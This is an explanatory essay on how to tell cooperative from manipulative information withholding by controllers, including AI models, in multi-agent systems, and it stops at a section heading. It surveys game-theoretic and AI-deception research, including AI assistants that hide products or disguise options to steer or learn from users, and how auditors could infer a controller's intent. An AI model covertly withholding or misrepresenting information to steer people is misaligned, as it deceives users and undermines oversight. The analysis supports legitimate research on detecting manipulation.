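# Distinguishing cooperative from manipulative information restriction in multi-agent systems

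## What separates cooperative from manipulative withholding

A multi-agent system is a set of decision makers, such as people, companies or AI programs, whose actions affect one another. In many such systems, one party controls what the others can see. For example, a marketplace chooses which bids its sellers may look at, and an AI model that coordinates other AI models chooses which results to pass along. Withholding information can leave all of the others better off, or it can steer them toward something that benefits only the party in control. Someone reading the messages afterwards may find the same gaps in both cases.

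*Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024) describes a small system of this kind. Twenty agents, each run by a large language model, repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In any single round, each player scores more by defecting, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A separate program decides how much of the others' past behaviour each agent sees. Its designers trained it to raise the agents' total score, so the stated reason for hiding a record is to keep cooperation going.

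Suppose a company runs such a program and offers the same reason. A log of messages shows what each agent received. Before believing that reason, an auditor would also need to know what the program held back, what the agents would have done with it, and how each agent's score would then have come out. The auditor would also need to know what objective the designers used in training and whether the agents knew that the program was filtering their view, neither of which is in the message log.

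### Definitions

The controller is the party that decides what information the other agents in a system receive. It may be a program, an AI model or a company. The state is the set of facts that affect the agents' payoffs and that the controller knows, at least in part, before the agents do. In the example above, the state is the record of who cooperated with whom. An information policy is the controller's rule for what it tells each agent in each state. The rule may be random, in which case it assigns a probability π(m | s) to each set of messages m in each state s. Full disclosure, the policy under which every agent learns everything the controller knows, is the baseline for every other policy. Collective welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, excluding the controller's.

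Withholding is cooperative when it serves the agents as a group and they would accept it if they knew the policy and the alternatives. It is manipulative when the controller chooses it to move the agents toward the controller's own goal and it leaves them worse off, usually without their knowing the policy or its purpose. A case can meet some of the conditions in either definition without meeting the others.

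### Less informative signals

The standard way to compare how informative two signals are comes from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it by garbling the other, which means blurring it or adding noise. Suppose one report describes an agent as cooperating "rarely", "sometimes" or "often", and a second report merges the last two categories. Anyone with the first report can write the second, but someone with only the second can't tell whether an agent in the merged category cooperates sometimes or often.

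*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) formally defines when one signal is at most as informative as another. Let X be a signal drawn from P(· | s) in state s. A signal with distribution Q(· | s) is at most as informative as X if there is a random function F such that F(X) has distribution Q(· | s) in every state s. The same F must work in every state because the person garbling X may use only the information about the state that X contains.

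Many pairs of signals can't be ranked by how informative they are. For example, a report of a partner's last move can't be derived from a report of its lifetime cooperation rate, or vice versa. It may therefore make no sense to ask which of two controllers withholds more. Any policy can still be compared with full disclosure, because every policy is a garbling of it.

A single decision maker who makes no mistakes never does worse with a more informative signal. That guarantee fails if other players can react to what she knows, or if she makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, leaving the person to expect its average value of 4. Suppose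 the person picks each setting with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, so that mistakes are common when the gap is small. The person's average payoff is then about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly can delete entries from a list of available software versions but cannot send a message. The assistant knows which versions will work on the machine, and its best policy is to delete the rest. Each deletion on its own makes the list less informative, but a human who knows the rule learns that every remaining version works. They therefore distinguish interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy, and they prove that when the two parties share a goal, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference at the policy level.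 An auditor who sees only a log of the deletions cannot tell whether the human ended up knowing less, because that depends on the assistant's rule and whether the human knew it.

### Withholding, lying and selective truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying, which requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a controller that sends nothing has not lied unless both sides have agreed to treat silence as a message. For example, if a blank record means "no defections" by convention, sending a blank on behalf of a defector is a lie.

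People can also mislead with true statements. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that the man has been ill for two weeks, but omits that she had a date with him the night before. A controller does the same when it shows an agent the three rounds in which a partner cooperated and leaves out the twenty in which the partner defected.

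Philosophers disagree about whether merely withholding information is ever deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan say it can be, for instance when one person hides a section of the newspaper so that another will not learn of an earthquake. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that keeping someone ignorant is different from giving them a false belief. In practice, an auditor can expose a false statement by comparing it with the facts, but can detect a misleading selection only if someone has kept the items that the controller left out.

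### Four candidate criteria

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with each axis and no consensus definition of manipulation. They study how AI systems influence people, but the same difficulties apply to a controller that filters what other agents see. Two criteria for judging such a controller, who benefits from its filtering policy and whether that policy is hidden, correspond to harm and covertness. The definitions above and the literature on deception add two more: whether the agents would accept the policy, and whether they end up with false beliefs.

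One way to tell cooperative from manipulative withholding is to check who benefits. In the game that Chen and colleagues use, two cooperators score 3 each and two defectors score 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Suppose agent A is about to defect, and agent B would also defect if it saw A's record. Under full disclosure, their total for the round is 2. If the controller hides the record and B cooperates, the total rises to 5, but B's score falls from 1 to 0. A controller rewarded for the total score would therefore earn more in that round by hiding the record. This makes a rise in the total weak evidence of cooperative intent unless the auditor also has the individual scores.

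Withholding information may be manipulative even if it benefits every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* considers someone who manipulates a friend out of sending a text that would rekindle an abusive relationship. The friend is better off, but honest persuasion would still have been preferable. Measuring benefit also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that "no recommender system" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed or a competitor's product, and the choice affects who appears worse off. Full disclosure is a clearer baseline for an information policy, but it can be unrealistic when agents could never read everything the controller knows.

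Whether the agents themselves accept the policy seems a better guide, since it leaves the valuation to them. Dowding and colleagues, writing about politics and public policy, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for the degree of manipulation. But an agent's acceptance can depend on whether it already knows its role. Agent B would reject the policy that hid A's record once it knew it would be B. If neither agent knew its role and each had an even chance of either, both might agree to the policy, because it would offer an average of 2.5 points against 1 under full disclosure. This assumes that B would still cooperate after learning the policy, a condition called obedience. Agents may also agree out of weakness, since one that depends on the controller for all of its information may accept almost any terms if the alternative is no information.

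The false-belief criterion has the most precise formulation. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it. Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.

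Their illustration is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. A target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but would score only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. When the signaller is weak, the target behaves exactly as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so it has a false belief and the signaller has deceived it.

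A policy of always defending carries no information. It is the extreme case of garbling, and it counts as deception under Ward's definition even though it involves no false statement. Yet a target that knows the policy can still correctly estimate the chance of weakness at 10 percent. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning probabilities that match the true frequencies, even while the assistant interferes with what she observes. They therefore call this interference rather than deception. An auditor who wants to count false beliefs must first choose between these two notions of belief, because they give opposite answers in the war game.

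False beliefs can also arise where nobody's interests conflict. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that misrepresents one of two computing nodes to a user to learn which type she prefers, so that it can choose better for her later. Conversely, manipulation can occur without false beliefs. The encyclopedia entry on manipulation describes an example from Moti Gorin in which James stands to inherit from Jacques and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him rational arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself, as James had hoped.

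Hidden policies are the most familiar sign of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably a prerequisite. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The encyclopedia's counterexamples are nagging and guilt trips, where the target usually knows what the other person wants. A controller could likewise announce that it will withhold useful warnings from any agent that refuses its tasks. Publishing that policy would not make it cooperative, whether one calls it manipulation or coercion.

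Secrecy does not reliably indicate manipulation either. Most users do not understand how the AI systems around them work, so many systems, including harmless ones, are covert by default. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. It also matters what is hidden, since a platform can publish its ranking rule but conceal the rule's purpose.

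### Intent in a trained controller

Manipulative withholding is defined partly by the controller's goal, which is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This condition is meant to exclude accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying out actions at random. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intent formally. Roughly, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and none of them was better according to its own utility function and model of the world. In a trained neural network, that function and model are usually implicit in millions or billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can simply look them up. The designers' intentions are no substitute, because a system can learn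 to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. The controller's own explanation is no substitute either, because the controller chooses what to say in it.

One stand-in is the training objective. A system has an incentive to influence something if its actions can affect its reward through that thing. By this test, a controller trained to maximize the agents' total score and one trained to maximize its own revenue both have an incentive to influence the agents' choices. They differ in whose payoff the reward measures, which an auditor with access to the training setup can check directly. The objective is useful but incomplete evidence. A system may fail to act on an incentive because its training was too short or its data too limited. A language model may also pick up manipulative habits from its training text, even if nothing in its objective rewards them.

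The other stand-in is how the policy would change if circumstances changed. Under Ward's account of intention, a sender intends an outcome if it would be content with a different policy were that outcome guaranteed. In the war game, a weak signaller defends, but if the target's decision is fixed at "do not attack", it prefers to retreat, which earns 3 points instead of 2. This shows that it defended in order to prevent the attack.

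The same test works on a controller. An auditor can hold the agents' choices fixed and check whether the controller now discloses what it used to hide. If it does, it was withholding to affect those choices. Cooperative and manipulative controllers both withhold for this reason, so the auditor also has to vary the objective. One could retrain or simulate the controller with different payoffs for the agents while holding its reward from other sources constant, and then do the reverse. Withholding that changes with the agents' payoffs suggests cooperation, while withholding that changes only with the controller's separate reward suggests manipulation. If the cooperative and manipulative objectives lead to the same policy in every situation tried, the auditor cannot tell them apart without constructing situations in which they conflict.

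Tests of this kind require a lot of computation. The deception check that Sahbane and colleagues built goes through every possible setting of a toy game and compares the policy with a reference policy, and they expect this exhaustive search may become intractable in larger problems. Removing the controller's influence altogether would be simpler, but it can prevent learning. In their second game, the sender can score only by influencing the target's actions, honestly or not, so training that cut the link between the sender's signal and the target's decision left the sender with nothing to learn.

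Some accounts of manipulation do not require intent. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* holds that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the target, so manipulation can be unintentional. According to Carroll and colleagues, US law requires intent for market manipulation, but UK law does not. Under a negligence standard, a controller with a revenue objective and no check on how its filtering affects the agents could count as manipulative without any plan to manipulate them.

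Many real controllers will be mixed cases. A platform's rule for hiding information may prevent a ruinous price war among its sellers and also earn the platform a higher commission. A policy may help most agents but harm a few, or it may start out helping agents and remain in place after it stops doing so. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the question. Game theory can establish who gains from a policy and whether informed agents would go along with it, but only for the payoffs in the model. Experiments with AI agents allow researchers to set the controller's objective and measure what happens to each agent. Logs can show a departure from an announced policy if they include what the controller withheld, but they usually contain little about why. For a deployed platform, outside data may show the effects on users, but learning the purpose generally requires an official investigation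 with access to internal documents.

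## Theory: how withholding can help the agents kept uninformed

More information can't hurt a lone decision maker who makes no mistakes, because she can always ignore it. In a group, other people usually learn it too, and their reactions move prices and fill up roads. No one can undo those effects by ignoring the information herself, so a controller that withholds it may be protecting the agents from one another's reactions.

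### News that destroys insurance

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an economy with a single good, corn, whose future harvest depends on which of two states occurs. Before anyone knows the state, people trade claims to corn in each one. In the paper's numerical example, everyone starts with a claim to 200 units in state a and 80 units in state b. Someone who learns privately that state a is coming can sell his claims on state b, which he alone knows to be worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns it, claims on state b lose their value at once and nobody can sell them. Everyone then consumes the same 200 units they would have without the news, so the community gains nothing from it.

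An announcement can harm people who start with different endowments. Suppose one farmer will harvest 150 units in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, another will harvest the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they trade before anyone knows the weather, each can be sure of 100 units. If someone announces the weather first, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to trade, so one ends up with 150 units and the other with 50. With logarithmic utility, which Hirshleifer also uses in his example, each farmer values that gamble the same as a certain 86.6 units, and so would give up as much as 13.4 units to keep the weather secret until they had traded. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of risk-averse people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent.

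An auditor can check whether this justification applies. It no longer applies once trading is over, because people who have already insured themselves lose nothing from the announcement. It is weaker if people could use the news productively, for instance by planting a different crop, because the gain from better planting must then be weighed against the lost insurance. It also does not excuse a controller that trades on the information it conceals, because where people only exchange goods, an informed trader gains at the others' expense.

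### Public signals that carry too much weight

Withholding can also help when nobody needs insurance. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied a large group of agents who each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close to an unknown quantity θ, and also wants to be closer to the others' numbers than its rivals are. The second aim has a constant weight r, between 0 and 1. Competition over this aim is zero-sum, so collective welfare depends only on how close the numbers are to θ.

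Everyone sees a noisy public signal y, and agent i also sees a noisy private signal xᵢ. Let α be the precision of the public signal, which is one divided by the variance of its noise, and let β be the precision of each private signal. The best estimate of θ gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, however, agent i chooses

aᵢ = [αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ] / [α + (1 − r)β].

The factor (1 − r) reduces the weight on the private signal. Both signals are informative about θ, but the public one also helps an agent predict what the others will do, because they have all seen it. Each agent therefore gives the public signal more weight than the best estimate of θ would. Any error in that signal then shifts every agent's action in the same direction, whereas errors in the private signals differ from agent to agent.

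The formula gives an average squared error of [α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]². When r = 0.75 and β = 1, the error is 1 with no public signal. If a controller adds a public signal with a precision of one eighth, the agents give it a weight of one third, although the best estimate would give it one ninth, and the error rises to 1.33. If they had used the best estimate, the error would have fallen to 0.89. The agents are behaving rationally, but the group would have been better off if the controller had withheld the signal.

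Morris and Shin connect this result to the release of official statistics. Australia, for example, moved from monthly to quarterly trade balance reports because noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found a similar sensitivity in a wider class of economies. When agents gain by acting alike, they respond more strongly to public information, and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile.

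How often the harm outweighs the benefit is disputed. Lars Svensson's *Social Value of Public Information* (2005), a reply that has the same main title as the paper it answers and appeared in a journal in 2006, argued that the model favours transparency except in very special circumstances. The error formula supports him. Making the public signal slightly more precise raises the error only if α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. Since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than one eighth, this can happen only when r is above one half and the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each agent's private signal. In the example above, the error is back to 1 once the public signal is half as precise as the private ones, and it is 0.68 when the two are equally precise. Svensson treats equal precision as a conservative benchmark, and welfare there is always higher than with no public signal.

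A controller that usually knows much more than the agents can't rely on this argument. If it knows θ exactly and announces it, everyone chooses θ and welfare is as high as it can be. The argument is more plausible when the controller has only a rough guess to broadcast and the agents are well informed and care a great deal about matching one another.

### Recommendations that agents will follow

Besides speaking or staying silent, a controller can tell different agents different things, or tell them only part of what it knows. Economists call the study of such policies information design. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) contrasts it with mechanism design, in which a planner guides people's behaviour with payments rather than by managing what they know.

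*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model with one sender and one receiver. The sender chooses an information policy and honestly tells the receiver what it is. The sender then sees the state and sends a message according to the policy. The receiver updates its beliefs and does what is best for itself. The theory assumes the sender commits to its policy and can't change it after seeing the state.

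The sender loses nothing by sending only recommended actions. Suppose two different messages would both lead the receiver to choose action a. If the sender merges them into the single message "do a", then a is still the best choice, because it was best in both cases. The merged message must satisfy a condition called obedience. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, π(a | s) the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and u(s, a) the receiver's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

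Σₛ P(s) π(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0.

The sum weights each state by how likely it is to occur together with the recommendation a. If the sum is negative for some a′, a receiver who knows the policy will do better on average by switching to a′ when it hears a. Even if the sum is never negative, the receiver may regret following the recommendation in a particular state, because obedience only has to hold on average over the states in which that recommendation is sent.

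The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended this condition to groups. Now π gives the probability of a whole list of recommendations, one for each agent. Write aᵢ for agent i's recommendation and a₋ᵢ for everyone else's. For every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ P(s) π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) [uᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all recommendations to the others. A policy that satisfies these inequalities is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. "Correlated" refers to the fact that one agent's recommendation can depend on another's. If the agents have no information of their own, the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the patterns of behaviour that some information policy can produce among rational agents who know that policy. An auditor who knows the payoffs can therefore rule out some explanations. If the agents'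 behaviour violates obedience, then either they did not know the real policy or they were not choosing in their own interests.

Obedience doesn't show that a policy is cooperative. The inequality omits the sender's payoff, and it compares following a recommendation with ignoring it, not with learning everything the sender knows. Obedience also doesn't guarantee that agents will listen, because there is always another equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and everyone ignores them. Lin and colleagues point out that AI agents trained together can easily reach this equilibrium, because a sender's messages are mostly random early in training and the receiver learns to disregard them.

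Telling agents less can make them more willing to follow recommendations. An agent that hears only a recommendation needs complying to be worthwhile on average, even if it would refuse in some situations had it known which one it was in. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) gives an example. The designer controls who joins a queue, who leaves, the order of service and what people know about their priority, but must give people a reason to join and to stay. Under a mild condition, the best design serves people in order of arrival and tells them nothing beyond the recommendations.

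### A cooperative policy on two roads

A small example shows how withholding information can help every agent. Many travellers, with a total mass of 1, choose between two roads. Road S always takes 1 unit of time. If a share x of the travellers uses road R, it takes x units in the good state and x + 2 in the bad state, when there has been an accident. The states are equally likely, and only the controller knows which one holds.

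Under full disclosure, everyone takes R in the good state, because R has a lower cost than S until x reaches 1, when R is full and both routes have a cost of 1. In the bad state, R has a cost of at least 2, so everyone takes S, at a cost of 1. If the controller says nothing, travellers expect R to have a cost of x + 1, which is never less than the cost of S, so everyone takes S, again at a cost of 1.

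Now suppose the controller recommends R to a randomly chosen half of the travellers in the good state and S to everyone else. In the bad state, it recommends S to everyone. If the travellers comply, half of them pay 0.5 in the good state and the other half pay 1.

| Policy | Average cost, good state | Average cost, bad state | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
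| Recommend R to a random half in the good state | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

The travellers will comply even if they know the policy. A traveller who hears "R" knows that the state is good and that R will cost 0.5, so she takes it. The probability that the state is good and she hears "S" is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the probability that the state is bad and she hears "S" is ½ × 1 = ½. A traveller who hears "S" therefore gives the good state a probability of ¼ ÷ (¼ + ½) = ⅓. R would cost her 0.5 in the good state and 2 in the bad state, for an average of ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.5, so she does better by staying on S.

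Even a planner who could assign each traveller to a road could not lower the average cost further. In the good state, the average cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is one half, and in the bad state it is lowest when nobody uses R. In both states, no traveller's cost is higher than the 1 it would have been under full disclosure, and for some it is lower. Each traveller has an equal chance of being in the half that benefits. By the criteria of benefit, acceptance and obedience, this is about as clear a case of cooperative restriction as one could construct.

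The policy works only because the controller tells different travellers different things. After any public announcement that leaves everyone believing the good state has probability p, travellers expect R to cost x + 2(1 − p). If R looks no better than S even when it is empty, everyone's expected cost is 1. Otherwise, travellers move to R until its expected cost equals that of S, which is also 1. The average expected cost is therefore 1 whatever the announcement. For the same reason, the policy fails if travellers compare their messages before setting off. Anyone who learned that another traveller had been recommended R would know that the state was good, and R would fill up again.

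Individual decisions made under this policy can look bad from the outside. On a good day, the controller knows that R is clear and has a cost of only 0.5, yet it sends half the travellers to S, where their cost is 1. An auditor could run a replay test, which reruns a decision with the withheld information restored. If the auditor restores it for a single traveller, she switches to R and lowers her cost by 0.5, so the controller appears to have harmed her. If the auditor restores it for everyone, they all take R and her cost is 1, the same as before. Only the second replay compares the policy with full disclosure. A controller with a stake in one of the roads could also send such messages for its own ends, and one that promised to choose the half at random could stop doing so without telling anyone.

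Research on more realistic traffic models supports the same conclusion. Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, show that suitable information policies can reduce congestion and raise welfare when road conditions are uncertain. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) applies the approach to cases where the number of travellers is unknown. It starts from a two-road example much like the one above, with costs of x and 5/6.

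Another way to restrict information is to tell some travellers everything and the rest nothing. On the two roads above, informing a random half gives the same average of 0.875, because the informed half takes R only in the good state and the uninformed half stays on S. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) finds that telling some commuters about incidents can improve traffic considerably, but telling too many can be counterproductive. It also describes a 1991 simulation by Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan in which even uninformed players benefited when others had information.

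However, the benefits need not be equal. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) analyses two parallel routes, one of which is prone to accidents. Average cost is lowest when only a limited fraction of travellers receive complete information, and in the worked example their costs are 7 percent lower than those of the other travellers. A policy that lowers the average cost may still be unfair if the same people are always in the informed group. To check whether they are, an auditor would need records of who received what information over many days.

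Similar effects occur outside road traffic. Escobar and Montes (2025) model families searching for school places and find that full transparency about the number of seats is never optimal. When seats are scarce, it makes families search too intensely, which worsens congestion. Telling each student which school they would like best reduces both search and congestion, so the best policy in this model discloses that information but withholds some information about seat numbers.

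These results apply to people who have already worked out how to respond to a policy, but real people take time to adjust. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which informing all users was counterproductive in the short run. Once people had adapted, informing some or all of them led to more efficient outcomes than informing nobody. Congestion caused by full disclosure in its first week is therefore a poor reason to withhold information permanently.

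### Assistants that hide things from people whose goals they share

Travellers on a congested road have partly conflicting interests, since each wants the others to stay off R. Emmons and colleagues tested whether withholding can also be useful when everyone wants the same outcome. They studied assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to learn her preferences as it goes. In their version, each party may also see only part of the world.

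An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative observation, whatever the human does. Because the alternative must have the same effect, an assistant that deletes a log to free up disk space isn't interfering if that is the only way to free it, but it is interfering if it could have freed the same space without touching the log.

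An assistant that shares the human's goals can have three incentives to interfere. One is to communicate something that only it knows, as the assistant that deletes incompatible software versions does. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine the assistant's. It also disappears if the assistant can send messages of unlimited length without penalty. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even for assistants that can write to their users.

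Without private information, sharing a goal can even lead an assistant to reveal its failures. In one example, the assistant tries to install a program on a machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant switches logging back on before it tries the installation, so the human sees any error message and knows whether to run the experiment.

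An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees in order to learn what she wants. In one example, she chooses between two computing nodes, both built around ordinary processors, and the choice is worth at most 1 to her. The assistant must later choose for her between an ordinary node and one built around graphics processors, and the right choice is worth 10. If the assistant disguises one of the first two nodes as a graphics node, it can learn from her choice which type she prefers. If she saw both nodes as they are and simply picked her favourite, the assistant would learn nothing about the later choice. She could instead use her first choice as a code for her preference, but the two of them would have to agree on the code beforehand. If they can talk freely in both directions, the assistant can ask her and has no need to interfere.

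The remaining incentive comes from human error, as in the example where a short summary served the human better than the full manual. Emmons and colleagues find that, in this example, the summary is better when the human's choices are more reliable, while the manual is better when she chooses almost at random. A more reliable human makes mistakes mostly when the gap in value between options looks small, and the summary never shows her a small gap.

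These incentives concern single actions. A whole policy counts as interfering if the assistant could have followed another rule that has the same effects on the world but leaves the human better informed, given that she knows which rule it follows. This standard is so demanding that an assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle can count as interfering, because a visible attempt would have shown her it was locked.

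Even by this standard, some optimal pair of policies is free of interference. If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, replacing its policy with the more informative one doesn't change the payoff, because the human can blur the extra information herself and act exactly as she did before. Among the optimal policies, the proof uses one that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. That policy may still involve individual acts of interference, as when the assistant deletes the incompatible versions from the list.

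This argument fails in the two-road example. If the controller revealed the state, the travellers could in principle act as if they knew less, with half of them staying on S. But each of those travellers would save time by switching to R, so they would not stay. The difference between the two results suggests a way to test a controller's reasons for withholding information. If the controller and the agents share one payoff, and the agents know the policy and use what they learn well, the controller never needs to leave them less informed overall. If it does, it should be able to point to conflicts among the agents, errors they would make, or something it could learn only by hiding information.

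A human who knows the assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs despite the interference, and Emmons and colleagues extend this result to two harder cases. If the assistant revises its policy between rounds, she also needs to know how it makes those revisions. If she is unsure which policy the assistant is following, calibrated beliefs about the possible policies are enough. The traveller who hears "S" is calibrated too. She thinks there is a one in three chance that the state is good, and over many days, it will be good about a third of the times she hears "S". If the controller secretly changed its policy, her estimate would no longer match the actual frequency.

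They also simulated the trade-off between hiding too little and hiding too much. A human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores between 0 and 1, one that the human can see and one that only the assistant may be able to see. The assistant can hide products but can't say anything about them. The human chooses among the remaining products, favouring those with higher scores that she can see. Across 30,000 simulated trials per setting, an assistant with no private scores did worse with each additional product it hid. The more private scores it had, the more it gained from hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by making the choice for her, hiding all but one product.

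The trade-off can be calculated for a human who always picks the product with the highest score she can see and an assistant that sees its own private scores for all five products. If the assistant hides nothing, the chosen product is worth 1.33 on average. If it hides the product with the worst private score, the average is 1.38, and if it hides the worst two or three, the average is 1.42. Hiding four lowers the average to 1.33 again because the human's own information is then wasted. If the two could share their scores, they would get 1.48. Hiding products is therefore a crude substitute for sharing scores, and an assistant that could easily have told the human what it knew has less reason to hide them. The simulation covers only one human and one assistant, and Emmons and colleagues have not yet tested their model of human error on real people.

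A single act of withholding is therefore not by itself evidence of manipulation. In the two-road example, the cooperative policy sends half the travellers to the slower road on every good day, even though the controller knows the other road is clear. One such act would be evidence of manipulation only if a manipulative controller were more likely to do it than a cooperative one. To judge that, an auditor needs to know the policy, the state on each day and what the controller told everyone else.

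## Theory: how a self-interested controller uses the same tools

An auditor can work out how a manipulative controller would act by finding the best information policy for a controller that cares only about its own payoff. Economists do this with the sender-receiver model described above, which they call Bayesian persuasion. The sender now wants the receiver to take a particular action. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) stresses that the receiver is still rational and knows the sender's policy.

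### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, just or not. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, so he can't hide an unwelcome finding, but he can choose an investigation less likely to produce one.

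With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor's best investigation produces a "guilty" report for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report, and the other 40 get an "innocent" report. A judge who sees a "guilty" report therefore considers guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent, so she convicts.

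| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. She still can't do better by ignoring the investigation. The obedience condition for "convict" holds with equality, since 0.3 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0. Her beliefs are also calibrated, because exactly half of the defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty. A policy can therefore pass both checks and still give the sender all the benefit.

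The only limit on the prosecutor is that a rational judge's beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start. Here she puts the probability of guilt at 0 in 40 percent of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60 percent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor wants as many cases as possible to reach 0.5, the point at which she convicts. To balance them, he makes her certain of innocence in the rest, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

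An auditor who checked only whether the prosecutor had handed over every result would find nothing wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 US Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Their prosecutor complies with it, because he gains his advantage by choosing what to investigate. The same mathematics applies to a sender that already knows everything and commits to an imprecise disclosure rule, such as a school that reports only coarse grades.

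The judge's indifference is a possible warning sign of manipulation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, under a sender's best policy, a receiver who takes the sender's least preferred action is certain that it is right. When she is left uncertain, she is usually indifferent between two actions. Under the cooperative policy in the two-road example, a traveller who hears "S" is not indifferent, since disobeying would lose her 0.5 on average. But a planner that serves the group may also have to push individuals to the point of indifference, and the pattern is less clear when receivers have private information.

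Indifference also makes the prosecutor's policy fragile, because even a little independent evidence after a "guilty" report would improve the judge's decisions. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) studies agents who receive signals from several sources and choose which one to use. A controller that runs one of those sources has to make its signal worth choosing. The paper's framework covers both competing and cooperating agents, and it allows for an adversarial controller that spreads misinformation.

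### Two roads and a controller that earns fees

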